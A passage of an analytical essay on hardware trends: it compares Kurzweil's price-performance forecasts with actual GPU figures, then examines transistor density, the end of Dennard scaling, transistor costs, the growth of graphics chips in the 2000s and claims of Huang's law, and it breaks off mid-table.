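The appendix to Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, lists record-holders for performance per dollar from 1939 to 2023, ending with Google's TPU v5e, a chip for neural networks. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay on his predictions, compares this list with his forecast of about 10^16 for 2023 and finds that the actual figure was two orders of magnitude lower.

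Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card with tensor cores, is a convenient example for 2025. It went on sale that January at a list price of $1,999 and is rated at about 105 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and about 1,680 trillion in FP4. The table also includes the card that Jurvetson used to extend Kurzweil's chart to 2016. That card cost $1,200 and ran at 11 trillion FLOP/s.

| Chip | Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Formula's prediction | Shortfall | Year when the formula reached this level |
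|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Titan X, FP32 | 2016 | 9 trillion | 65 trillion | 7-fold | 2013 |
| Google TPU v5e | 2023 | About 100 trillion | 10,700 trillion | About 100-fold | 2017 |
| RTX 5090, FP32 | 2025 | 52 trillion | 50,000 trillion | 960-fold | 2016 |
| RTX 5090, FP4 | 2025 | 840 trillion | 50,000 trillion | 60-fold | 2020 |

Jurvetson described the Titan X as "perfectly on the line". Its value was a seventh of the formula's, but Kurzweil's chart covers so many orders of magnitude that a sevenfold error moves a point by only about 5% of the chart's height.

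These comparisons are rough. Consumer prices in the United States nearly doubled between 2000 and 2025, so in year-2000 dollars the RTX 5090 offers almost twice as much speed per $1,000 as the table shows. But a graphics card is not a complete computer, and many buyers paid more than the list price. Nvidia also advertises an FP4 speed twice as high, which counts calculations that the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. No plausible combination of these adjustments would eliminate the 60-fold gap.

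The number format is a more serious complication. Kurzweil wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the kind of calculation that neural networks use, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary arithmetic. FP4 is therefore the fairest comparison for his headline prediction, and a fairer target for FP32 is 100 times lower. The RTX 5090 misses that lower target by a factor of about ten. Google designed the TPU v5e for low-precision arithmetic, so Kurzweil's own figure for 2023 already includes the benefit of lower precision.

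Oddly, the hundredfold saving did not bring Kurzweil's forecast forward. The formula fits twentieth-century computers, which had no such saving, and even without it reaches his estimate of the brain's capacity, 2 × 10^16, in late 2023, the year he gives. He was therefore allowing ordinary computing to fall 100-fold behind the curve as long as neural-network arithmetic made up the difference. He was right that neural-network arithmetic would become much cheaper, but on the RTX 5090, switching from FP32 to FP4 cuts its price by a factor of 16.

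Computing has fallen further behind Kurzweil's forecast over time, which suggests that his formula's growth rate is too high, not just its level. In FP32, the delay grew from about three years in 2016 to nine in 2025. Even if one switches to FP4 for the later chip, it grew to more than five. Kurzweil could reply that his forecast is only late, since he has always said that an error of an order of magnitude or two moves his dates by only a few years, but this would be convincing only if the delay were constant.

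### The slowdown of the 2010s

In Muehlhauser and Rieber's series, speed per dollar grew about 3,000-fold between 2000 and 2014, or 77% a year. That is almost exactly the rate Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000. But under the formula the rate should have kept rising, for a total of about 6,500-fold, so growth was already steady rather than accelerating. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, also concluded that computations per dollar had so far kept to an exponential trend.

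AI Impacts found a much slower rate when it looked only at GPUs, which offered the most calculations per dollar. It collected the rated FP32 speeds and launch prices of Nvidia and AMD cards, along with Intel's Xeon Phi processors. Between about 2011 and 2017, the best speed per dollar grew at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. At the slower rate, speed per dollar would grow two- to fourfold in six years, while Kurzweil's formula predicts about 60-fold growth from 2011 to 2017.

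Rated speeds can be misleading, so AI Impacts repeated the analysis with results from Passmark, a website that collects measured scores and current prices. AI Impacts tracked a card near the top of each year's list instead of the best one, because the most extreme entries were often errors. Performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold in about 12 years, which agrees with the other estimate.

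Neither dataset showed growth slowing further between 2011 and 2017. The rate seems to have dropped to a lower level and stayed there, which is the kind of unexplained break that Nagy and colleagues warned about. By contrast, a list on Wikipedia implied that the price of a billion FLOP/s had fallen tenfold every three years since 1997. AI Impacts could not verify the figures, and the listed price for 2015 was less than a tenth of any price it could find on the market.

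The FP32 figures also leave out the gains from lower precision, which became much more important after 2017. Between the Titan X and the RTX 5090, FP32 speed per dollar doubled only about every three and a half years, roughly the pace AI Impacts found. Using the RTX 5090's FP4 speed instead shortens the doubling time to about 16 months.

Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. Reaching that from about 10^14 in 2023 would require a doubling every six or seven months for 22 years. *Halfway to the Singularity* suggests an upper limit of 10^19 for 2045, which would require a doubling every 16 months, and describes 10^15 to 10^16 as much more likely. The lower end of that range already looks too pessimistic if FP4 calculations count, since the RTX 5090 comes close to 10^15.

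The curve has stopped bending upward, but whether it is now straight or bending down depends on the number format. By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, and speed per dollar was doubling every 1.2 years. Measured from there to the RTX 5090's FP32 speed, the average doubling time is about 1.7 years, so the curve has bent down. Measured to the card's FP4 speed, the average is about 1.4 years, which is close to a straight line.

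## How fast has transistor density grown since 2000?

"Faster than Moore's Law" can mean faster than the ideal doubling every two years, or faster than the growth in transistor density that manufacturers have achieved. If chip speed doubles every two and a half years, it grows more slowly than the ideal but faster than transistor density has grown since 2010.

The table shows the density of seven of Nvidia's largest GPUs, calculated from published transistor counts and areas. A "process", or "node", is one generation of manufacturing methods.

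| GPU | Year | Process | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Millions per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce2 GTS | 2000 | 180 nm | 25 million | 88 | 0.28 |
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | 90 nm | 681 million | 484 | 1.4 |
| GeForce GTX 480 | 2010 | 40 nm | 3.0 billion | 529 | 5.7 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 15.3 billion | 610 | 25 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54.2 billion | 826 | 66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm family | 80 billion | 814 | 98 |
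| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 5 nm family | 92.2 billion | 750 | 123 |

Transistor density doubled every 2.3 years from 2000 to 2010, every 2.9 years from 2010 to 2020, and every 5.2 years from 2020 to 2025. These figures are approximate, because density also depends on what designers put on the chip. The H100 and the RTX 5090 use the same manufacturing process, yet their densities differ by 25%.

The number of transistors per chip, which Moore's Law describes, grew faster than density. It rose 120-fold in the 2000s, doubling every 1.4 years, as density increased 20-fold and chip area sixfold. Sun and colleagues likewise found that smaller transistors alone had not kept up with Moore's Law, and that larger GPUs closed part of the gap. Larger chips can add little more, because the A100 is already close to the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print at once. Manufacturers can still raise the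 count by putting several pieces of silicon in one package, which is why Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, prefers to measure density.

Zhang estimated the doubling time at more than three years and proposed replacing Moore's Law with a formula in which the logarithm of density grows in proportion to x/ln x, where x is the number of years since 1943. The formula understates the slowdown, because it implies that the growth rate fell by only 6% between 2000 and 2025, while the rate on Nvidia's chips fell by more than half.

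### Process by process

Transistor density in Intel's processors doubled only every 2.9 years from 2002 to 2012, according to the economist Kenneth Flamm in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021). Flamm digitised a chart that Intel showed its shareholders in 2015. New processes arrived every two years, and each one shrank the area per transistor by 38%, instead of the 50% needed for density to double. Flamm finds it puzzling that the reduction was exactly the same five times in a row, and suspects that Intel drew a trend line instead of averaging real chips.

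For later processes, the table uses figures for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's main AI chips. The first three TSMC rows come from estimates in *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of older processes. The last row uses TSMC's claim that its new N2 process is 1.15 times as dense as N3E, a version of its 3 nm process. Tom's Hardware reports this claim in *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm class chips*.

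| Step | Time taken | Density gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 130 nm to 22 nm | 10 years (2002–2012) | 10.9-fold | 2.9 years |
| Intel, 22 nm to 14 nm | 2 years (2012–2014) | 2.1-fold | 1.9 years |
| TSMC, 16 nm to 7 nm | 3 years (2015–2018) | 2.9-fold | 2.0 years |
| TSMC, 7 nm to 5 nm | 2 years (2018–2020) | 1.8-fold | 2.3 years |
| TSMC, 5 nm to 3 nm | 2.5 years (2020–2022) | 1.6-fold | 3.8 years |
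| TSMC, N3E to N2 | 2 years (2023–2025) | 1.15-fold | 10 years |

On this evidence, manufacturing processes in the 2010s nearly kept pace with Moore's law, but the density of finished chips grew less. The A100 is 2.6 times as dense as the P100, compared with an estimated 2.9-fold gain from the change of process. The H100 is 1.5 times as dense as the A100, compared with a 1.8-fold gain from the change of process. Intel also fell behind after 2014, taking five years to release its next process.

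Both tables show the slowdown of the 2020s. TSMC says its next process, A16, will increase density by at most another 10%. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the numbers* (2026) notes that the company once advertised A16 for late 2026 but now lists it for 2027.

### What "7 nm" measures

A process name in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) used to be a real length. According to Samuel Moore's IEEE Spectrum article *The Node Is Nonsense*, it matched two dimensions that were roughly equal until the mid-1990s. One was the length of the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off. The other was the half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, which halved the area of a transistor.

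Chipmakers then began to shrink gates faster than wires, because shorter gates switch faster. The 130 nm process had 70 nm gates. By 2011, Intel's 22 nm process had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch. Intel veteran Paolo Gargini told Samuel Moore that the name had "by then absolutely no meaning". In the "5 nm" generation, wires repeat every 36 nm, so the half-pitch is 18 nm.

Taking process node names literally overstates the growth in transistor density. If the names were actual measurements, going from 130 nm to 14 nm would multiply density by (130/14)², or 86, but Intel's figures show a 23-fold gain. Going from 3 nm to 2 nm would multiply it by 2.25, but the actual gain is 1.15-fold.

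Process names also mislead when used to compare manufacturers. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* reports density estimates by the analysis firm TechInsights for each company's smallest standard logic circuits: 313 million transistors per mm² for TSMC's N2, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2. The name 18A refers to 1.8 nm, the smallest size in the three names, but Intel's process is about a quarter less dense than TSMC's. TechInsights made these estimates before the processes entered production, and they cover only the densest circuits, which designers mix with larger, faster ones. All three processes were in use by 2026, according to TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison*, but the first products were not AI chips for data centres.

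### Logic, memory and wiring

A processor contains logic circuits, which do calculations, and SRAM, a fast memory that stores data near them. SRAM usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. These cells repeat in a regular pattern, so engineers can pack them more tightly than logic. A test block of SRAM on TSMC's 5 nm process reached the equivalent of 286 million transistors per mm², far more than any GPU in the table above.

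SRAM cells have been harder to shrink because they were already so compact. A cell stayed at about 0.021 square micrometres from TSMC's 5 nm process to N3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A*. TrendForce reports that N2 stores 11% more bits per mm² than the 3 nm process, but sources disagree on whether the cell itself shrank. Van Gerven (2025), in *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements*, gives the N2 cell's area as 0.0175 square micrometres. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, gives 0.021 and explains that TSMC reduced the space used by the circuits around the cells.

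A chip's overall density can grow more slowly than its logic density because memory and analogue circuits may shrink less. TSMC's 1.15-fold figure assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM (a type of memory) and 20% analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. PhoneArena's *Upcoming iPhones are going to rock. Here's why* reports a 20% gain for logic alone. If logic shrinks by a factor of 1.2, SRAM by 1.11 and analogue circuits not at all, the new chip needs 50/1.2 + 30/1.11 + 20, or about 89% of the old area. Its density therefore rises about 1.13-fold, close to TSMC's figure. If logic doubled in density and the rest stayed the same size, the chip's density would rise only 1.33-fold.

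As processors became more complex, Intel's designers also had to leave more space between transistors for wiring. Flamm gives this as the main reason Intel's area per transistor shrank by less than half each time.

Density figures depend heavily on how density is measured. In 2020, a group of academics proposed replacing process names with the densities of logic, memory and the links between them. Samuel Moore gives their example of the best current logic density as 260 million transistors per mm² in one article and 38 million in another, *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology*.

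### Dennard scaling and its end

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used proportionally less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for this in 1974. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) goes through them for a new process that makes every dimension 0.7 times as large:

1. The area of a transistor falls by half, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.
2. Engineers reduce the voltage to 0.7 times its old value, which keeps the electric field constant.
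3. Signals have less far to travel, so delays also fall to 0.7. The clock speed, which is the number of steps the processor takes each second, can rise 1.4-fold.
4. Capacitance, the charge a circuit holds per volt, falls to 0.7.
5. The power used in switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half.

Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, and each uses half as much power, so the chip runs 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter.

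The weak point was voltage. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and engineers keep the supply voltage well above it so that the circuit is fast and reliable and leaks little current. When they can no longer lower the supply voltage, the calculation in step 5 becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, and the power per mm² doubles.

*Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2005, when cooling began to dominate the cost and performance of computers. Clock speeds had already stalled around 2004. Transistors kept shrinking, but designers could no longer run them all at full speed. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) notes that some transistors must stay off at any moment to prevent overheating.

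In Flamm's measurements of Intel desktop processors, performance on a set of standard programs that use whole-number arithmetic grew 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 17% a year from 2005 to 2012. In Intel's figures, density grew about 27% a year from 2002 to 2012. Performance on a single task, which had easily outpaced density, fell behind it. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, but these help only when programmers can divide the work among them.

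GPUs lost less because their work is easy to divide. Their clock speeds also started much lower and tripled from about 600 million steps a second to 1.8 billion by 2019. Sun and colleagues found that GPU power per mm² stayed fairly constant until the 7 nm process, and concluded that Dennard scaling had broadly held until then. But power per mm² would also stay constant if designers limited clock speeds and voltages to what a fan could cool, so this is weak evidence for Dennard scaling.

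### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

Manufacturers make many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A transistor's cost is its area multiplied by the cost of processing each mm² of wafer. For decades, the processing cost per mm² stayed roughly constant because manufacturers periodically switched to larger wafers. Halving a transistor's area every three years therefore reduced its cost by 21% a year, and halving it every two years by almost 30% a year. Manufacturers last switched to larger wafers around 2002. In Intel's 2015 figures, the cost per mm² rose 2.5-fold between 2002 and 2014, but the cost of a transistor still fell by 89%.

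Flamm doubts these figures because they contradict what Intel told investors in 2012. The 2012 figures showed the cost of a transistor falling ninefold between the 90 nm and 22 nm processes, with the decline slowing. The later figures showed it falling less than fourfold over that period, then faster afterward. He thinks Intel switched from the density of real chips to a theoretical measure that ignores the extra space for wiring. In the 2015 presentation, Intel also forecast that transistor costs would fall 21% a year with the next process. That process arrived about two years late, which cuts the rate to under 10% a year even if the forecast saving was correct.

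Other companies reported that the cost per transistor had stopped falling. Nvidia and AMD complained about costs at 20 nm and skipped that process, so their graphics chips stayed at 28 nm from 2011 to 2016. In 2023, Milind Shah of Google told a conference that transistor costs had "stalled at 28 nm", and Or-Bach took this as confirmation of his 2014 claim. Or-Bach runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, so he stands to gain if ordinary shrinking fails. *Defying Moore* estimates instead that costs fell by nearly half between 12 nm and 5 nm, and then by only 4% between 5 nm and 3 nm, but its own wafer prices and areas imply a fall of about 21% for that last step.

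Some of the disagreement comes from fixed costs. A set of masks, the stencils for printing a chip's pattern, cost at least $10 million at 14 nm. That adds $2,000 per wafer when spread over 5,000 wafers, but $20,000 when spread over 500, which is more than twice the cost of making the wafer. Intel sells hundreds of millions of processors, so its transistors could keep getting cheaper while a smaller company's became more expensive.

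The evidence that transistor costs have risen for everyone since 28 nm is therefore weak, but the old decline of 20 to 30% a year has clearly ended. Hutcheson now argues that wafer costs are rising faster than density (*Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, 2025). By TSMC's density figure, N2 makes transistors cheaper only if an N2 wafer costs less than 15% more than an N3E wafer. *Defying Moore* put the previous increase in wafer cost, from 5 nm to 3 nm, at 24%.

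### Density doubling times

The rates below are a fair benchmark for the speed of chips of similar size.

| Benchmark | Doubling time | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law (1975 version) | 2 years | 32-fold |
| Nvidia GPUs, 2000–2010 | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| Intel processors, 2002–2012 | 2.9 years | 11-fold |
| Nvidia GPUs, 2010–2020 | 2.9 years | 11-fold |
| Nvidia GPUs, 2020–2025 | 5.2 years | 4-fold |
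| TSMC processes, 5 nm to N2, 2020–2025 | 6.4 years | 3-fold |

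## Did graphics chips outpace Moore's Law in the 2000s?

Graphics chips outpaced Moore's Law in peak arithmetic speed, which doubled about every 16 months in Nvidia's flagship GPUs between 2004 and 2010. These chips drew images for games, and almost nobody sold a chip designed for neural networks in that decade. A claim that AI chips outpaced Moore's Law in the 2000s is therefore about graphics chips that people later used for AI.

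### Claims made at the time

The boldest claims came from Nvidia, whose chief scientist, Kirk (2002), said in *How Long can Graphics Chips Exceed Moore's Law?* that graphics performance had recently nearly doubled every six months. Kirk thought such growth was "not only possible, but inevitable". The slogan "Moore's Law cubed" describes the same rate if Moore's Law means a doubling every 18 months, as it is commonly misquoted. Speed then grows 1.59-fold a year, and 1.59 cubed is about 4, or two doublings a year.

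The Stanford computer scientist Pat Hanrahan mentioned a similar Nvidia claim, "three times faster than Moore's Law", when he announced a lecture. Hanrahan (2001), in *Why is Graphics Hardware So Fast?*, put the earlier performance growth of Silicon Graphics workstations at about 75% a year. Two years later he seems to have given a much higher figure. A listener's notes, Gargus (2003), *Link about GPUs entering computing mainstream*, record that GPUs were becoming 2.4 times as fast each year, in a trend that began with Silicon Graphics machines of the mid-1980s. Compounded over 18 years, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of about 300, so they can't both describe the same thing.

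Early graphics chips were small and simple, which left room for very fast growth. *The GPU Computing Tipping Point*, a keynote by Nvidia's chief executive (Huang, 2009), lists 3 million transistors for the RIVA 128 and 23 million for the GeForce 256. Nvidia released these chips in 1997 and 1999, so the number of transistors doubled about every nine months. The next chip on the list, the GeForce FX of 2003, had 125 million transistors, which means the number doubled every 17 months.

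*A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) gives more careful figures. A graphics chip builds a scene out of triangles, and the survey tracked how many triangle corners (vertices) a chip could process and how many screen points (pixels) it could draw each second.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
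| Vertices per second | 130% | 10 months | 4,100-fold |
| Pixels per second | 70% | 16 months | 200-fold |
| CPU performance | 40% | 2.1 years | 29-fold |

The 70% rate is about what better manufacturing would produce if designers turned every extra transistor into drawing speed. NVIDIA's *GPU Gems 2* estimates that each year the number of components on a chip grew 50% and transistors became 15% faster, which together give growth of about 73% a year (1.5 × 1.15). Vertex processing must have had another source of growth, perhaps a rising share of the chip.

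Neither graphics measure counts arithmetic, so Owens and colleagues also reported a direct test of arithmetic speed. The GeForce 7800 GTX of 2005 reached 165 billion FLOP/s, three times the 53 billion of the 6800 Ultra from the year before, with only 36% more transistors. But the test favored the newer chip because it counted only multiply-adds, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Each pixel processor on the 7800 GTX could start two multiply-adds at once, while each one on the 6800 Ultra could start one, plus a separate multiplication that the test didn't count.

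### Why extra transistors helped GPUs more

CPUs and GPUs use the same kinds of transistors, so the difference in growth came mainly from design. Engineers design a CPU to finish each task quickly. Many programs need the result of one step before they can start the next, so a CPU has circuits that predict which instructions will come next and reorder them to avoid delays. It also has large caches, which keep data close to the arithmetic units.

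GPU designers care more about how much work the chip finishes each second than about how long each task takes. Owens, Houston and colleagues point out in *GPU Computing* that people see on a scale of milliseconds, while a processor's steps take nanoseconds, about a million times less. A single pixel can therefore take thousands of steps to process without anyone noticing, as long as millions of pixels are ready on time. When one batch of pixels has to wait for data from memory, the GPU works on another batch.

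*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) lists the specifications of two chips. Intel's Core i7-960, a CPU with four cores, had 700 million transistors and a peak FP32 speed of 102 billion FLOP/s. Nvidia's GTX 280, a GPU, had 1.4 billion transistors and 240 arithmetic units, which could reach 622 billion FLOP/s if each multiply-add counts as two operations. The GPU therefore had twice as many transistors as the CPU but about six times the peak arithmetic speed.

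More than half of the CPU's transistors were in its largest cache, which held 8 megabytes and needed about 400 million transistors at the usual six per bit. The GPU's 30 local buffers held 16 kilobytes each and needed about 24 million transistors in all, less than 2% of its total. The GPU had other on-chip memory, but no cache close to that size.

If a new manufacturing process doubles the number of transistors on a chip, a GPU designer can double the number of arithmetic units, and the GPU can then work on twice as many pixels at once. Doubling the number of cores on a CPU may speed up a program much less. If a tenth of the program's work has to run in sequence, no number of extra cores will make it more than ten times as fast.

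In the abstract *K3 Moore's Law in the Era of GPU Computing*, Lu (2010) described the GPU as the "next paradigm" after the CPU, much as Kurzweil might have. But a GPU only arranges transistors differently and doesn't introduce a new kind of switch, as the transistor did when it replaced the vacuum tube. Moving a calculation from a CPU to a GPU gives a one-time gain, after which growth again depends on more transistors, faster ones or further changes in design.

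### Five flagship GPUs

The table uses the published specifications of Nvidia's flagship cards. Owens and colleagues measured the 2004 speed, and the later speeds are theoretical peaks, all counting a multiply-add as two operations.

| GPU | Year | Transistors | Area (mm²) | Millions per mm² | FP32 speed (billion FLOP/s) | FLOP/s per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 3 | 2001 | 57 million | 128 | 0.45 | Not comparable | Not comparable |
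| GeForce 6800 Ultra | 2004 | 222 million | 287 | 0.77 | 53 | 239 |
| GeForce 8800 GTX | 2006 | 681 million | 484 | 1.4 | 346 | 508 |
| GeForce GTX 280 | 2008 | 1.4 billion | 576 | 2.4 | 622 | 444 |
| GeForce GTX 480 | 2010 | 3.0 billion | 529 | 5.7 | 1,345 | 448 |

Mixing a measured speed with theoretical ones matters little here, because Owens, Houston and colleagues report that the 8800 GTX could sustain over 330 billion FLOP/s, more than 95% of its peak.

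The GeForce 3 has no comparable speed figure because most of its arithmetic was not programmable. According to Peddie (2025) in *The Evolution of Shaders*, it introduced programmable shaders, small programs that control how a scene looks. But circuits built for set tasks still did most of the work on pixels, typically with 8 bits per colour. Floating-point arithmetic for pixels arrived in 2002 with a rival chip, ATI's Radeon 9700. A trend line for programmable FP32 speed that began in 2001 would start near zero and make the later growth look enormous.

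Counting the fixed circuits has the opposite effect. Hanrahan mentioned quoted speeds of 50 to 100 billion FLOP/s for the graphics chips of 2001, at least as fast as the programmable arithmetic of 2004. From that starting point, speed grew only 13- to 27-fold by 2010, compared with 23-fold under Moore's Law. Much of the apparent growth in programmable speed was therefore the conversion of fixed arithmetic into arithmetic that people could use for other things. That was a real gain for anyone who wanted to train a neural network, which was impossible with circuits that only blended colours.

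The six years from 2004 to 2010 allow a fairer comparison.

| Quantity | Growth, 2004–2010 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 7.3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Moore's Law | 8-fold | 2 years |
| Transistors per chip | 13.5-fold | 1.6 years |
| FP32 speed, including vertex processors in 2004 | 18-fold | 1.4 years |
| FP32 speed, pixel processors only in 2004 | 25-fold | 1.3 years |

The table has two rows for speed because the 6800 Ultra had separate processors for pixels and vertices, and the measured 53 billion FLOP/s covers only the pixel processors. The vertex processors could have added roughly 40%. Later chips used the same arithmetic units for both jobs.

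Speed therefore grew 62 to 72% a year, close to the 70% that Owens and colleagues gave for pixels. Kirk's doubling every six months would have produced a 4,096-fold increase over the same period. Nvidia launched both the 6800 Ultra and the GTX 480 at $499, so speed per dollar grew as fast as speed. Flagship cards from two years are a small sample, and Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* finds that speed per dollar doubled more slowly, about every 2.5 years, across GPUs from 2006 to 2021.

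### Seventy times faster, or two and a half?

Peak speed is only useful if real programs can get near it. Two studies tested this on the same GPU, the GTX 280, and got very different results.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used graphics processors (GPUs) to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. Other researchers had used GPUs for neural networks in 2006, but Raina and colleagues wanted to train a network with 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The published networks they found had fewer than four million. They compared the GPU training with the same training on a dual-core CPU, using a highly optimised library for matrix arithmetic on the CPU.

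Moving data on and off the graphics card was a serious obstacle. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was spent on arithmetic. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the network's parameters in the GPU's memory and sent the training examples over in large batches. The table gives the time to process a million examples, including the transfers.

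| Parameters in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13-fold |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16-fold |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68-fold |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73-fold |

The gains were smaller on other tasks. A network in which each unit took input from only a patch of the image trained about ten times as fast on the GPU. Sparse coding, which represents each image as a combination of a few building blocks, ran 5 to 15 times as fast.

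Lee and colleagues, all at Intel, wanted to know why so many studies had found speed-ups of 10 to 1,000 times. They compared the GTX 280 GPU with the Core i7-960 CPU on 14 short, demanding routines that divide well into parallel parts, including matrix multiplication, sorting and collision detection for games, using code tuned for each chip. On average, the GPU was 2.5 times as fast by geometric mean, or 3.6 times by ordinary mean. It was about 15 times as fast at collision detection, where it could use circuits designed for textures, but slower than the CPU at sorting and at one physics task.

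Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so matrix multiplication is the most relevant of the 14 results. The GPU was 3.9 times as fast on it, which is still far below 73.

Part of the difference comes from the CPUs. The Core i7 had four cores, while the CPU in the neural-network study had two at almost the same clock speed. The dual-core chip's theoretical peak was about 51 billion FLOP/s, a twelfth of the GPU's, so speed-ups of 13 and 16 on the smaller networks are roughly what you would expect from the specifications. Against a four-core CPU, they would have been closer to seven or eight.

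The 68-fold and 73-fold results need another explanation. Raina and colleagues say that large matrices suit the GPU because it can divide the work among more of its units, but their timings suggest that the CPU's slowdown on larger networks mattered more. Between the second and third rows of the table, the network became 8.8 times as large. The GPU took 7.5 times as long, so it became slightly more efficient, while the CPU took 31 times as long. If the CPU's time had grown in proportion to the network, the speed-up would have been 19-fold instead of 68-fold. The timings don't show why the CPU slowed down so much, but better-tuned code might have prevented it, as Lee and colleagues would expect.

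Data transfers cannot explain the difference, because they would have the opposite effect. Raina and colleagues included them, while Lee and colleagues left them out, which favoured the GPU. Gregg and Hazelwood argue in *Where is the Data?* that a comparison of CPUs and GPUs means little unless it specifies where the data starts.

Lee and colleagues' choice of chips favoured Intel. The blogger mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that they had compared a two-year-old GPU, the GTX 280, with a recent CPU. The GTX 480, which was on sale by the time their paper appeared, had 2.2 times the GTX 280's peak speed. Using it could have raised the GPU's advantage in matrix multiplication to about eight times.

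Nvidia's spokesman Andy Keane complained in Tom's Hardware's *Intel: GPUs Only 14x Faster Than CPUs* that it was unclear which programs Intel had run, although the paper names all 14. He argued more convincingly that the real myth was that programmers could easily get good performance from multi-core CPUs. Few researchers had Intel's engineers to tune their code, so some may well have gained far more than 2.5-fold by switching to a GPU.

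The 70-fold and 2.5-fold speed-ups each compare two chips at one moment, so neither shows whether GPUs were improving faster or slower than Moore's Law.

### Bigger chips, higher clock speeds and more power

The 25-fold growth in FP32 speed between 2004 and 2010 is the product of a 7.3-fold increase in transistor density, a 1.8-fold increase in chip area and a 1.9-fold increase in speed per transistor. Counting the vertex processors in 2004 lowers the last factor to 1.4. Density grew slightly slower than Moore's Law predicts, so all of the GPUs' lead came from larger chips and more arithmetic per transistor.

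The gain in speed per transistor came early. The 8800 GTX had three times as many transistors as the 6800 Ultra, and its arithmetic units ran at 1.35 GHz instead of about 400 MHz. After 2006, speed per transistor fell slightly, as speed doubled about every 1.7 years and transistor counts doubled a little faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives a similar doubling time of 1.67 years for FP32 speed in a later class of chips.

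Without the higher clock speed, speed per transistor would have fallen by nearly half between 2004 and 2010. The GTX 480 could do 7.5 times as many multiply-adds per clock cycle as the 6800 Ultra but had 13.5 times as many transistors. Designers used many of the extra transistors to make GPUs more flexible. The GPUs described in the 2007 survey could not do integer or 64-bit arithmetic, but later ones could do both and were better at handling branches in a program.

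Sun and colleagues also found that higher clock speeds contributed most to GPU performance, followed by larger chips and higher power limits. However, their data run from 2000 to 2019, and the biggest jump in clock speed they found came in 2016. Their evidence on power is more useful for the 2000s. Power use by flagship GPUs rose from about 150 watts to about 300, a level they first reached around 2010 to 2012. It then rose more slowly because air and water cooling could not remove much more heat.

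Sun and colleagues estimate that GPU speed per watt doubled every three to four years, which is 6- to 10-fold growth per decade, compared with 32-fold for Moore's Law. However, FP32 speed per mm² of silicon grew faster than Moore's Law between 2004 and 2010, increasing 10- to 14-fold rather than 8-fold.

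## Did AI chips outpace Moore's Law in the 2010s and after?

AI chips outpaced Moore's Law in the arithmetic that neural networks use most. The top FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 1.4 years between 2007 and 2025. Their ordinary FP32 speed doubled about every 2.3 years, a little slower than Moore's Law. FP16 speed per dollar doubled about every two years, the same rate as Moore's Law.

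Most of the gap between FP16 and FP32 comes from two changes to Nvidia's designs. The company added FP16 hardware in 2016, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in one instruction.

### The wording of Huang's law

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the claim known as Huang's law in several forms. Epoch AI quotes his original claim as a "25x improvement every 5 years". *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Emanuele Del Sozzo and three colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech, describes his version from the 2024 Computex trade show as a thousandfold gain in eight years. In January 2025 Huang claimed a thousandfold gain in ten years, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia CEO says his AI chips are improving faster than Moore’s Law*.

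| Version | Claimed gain | Doubling time | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
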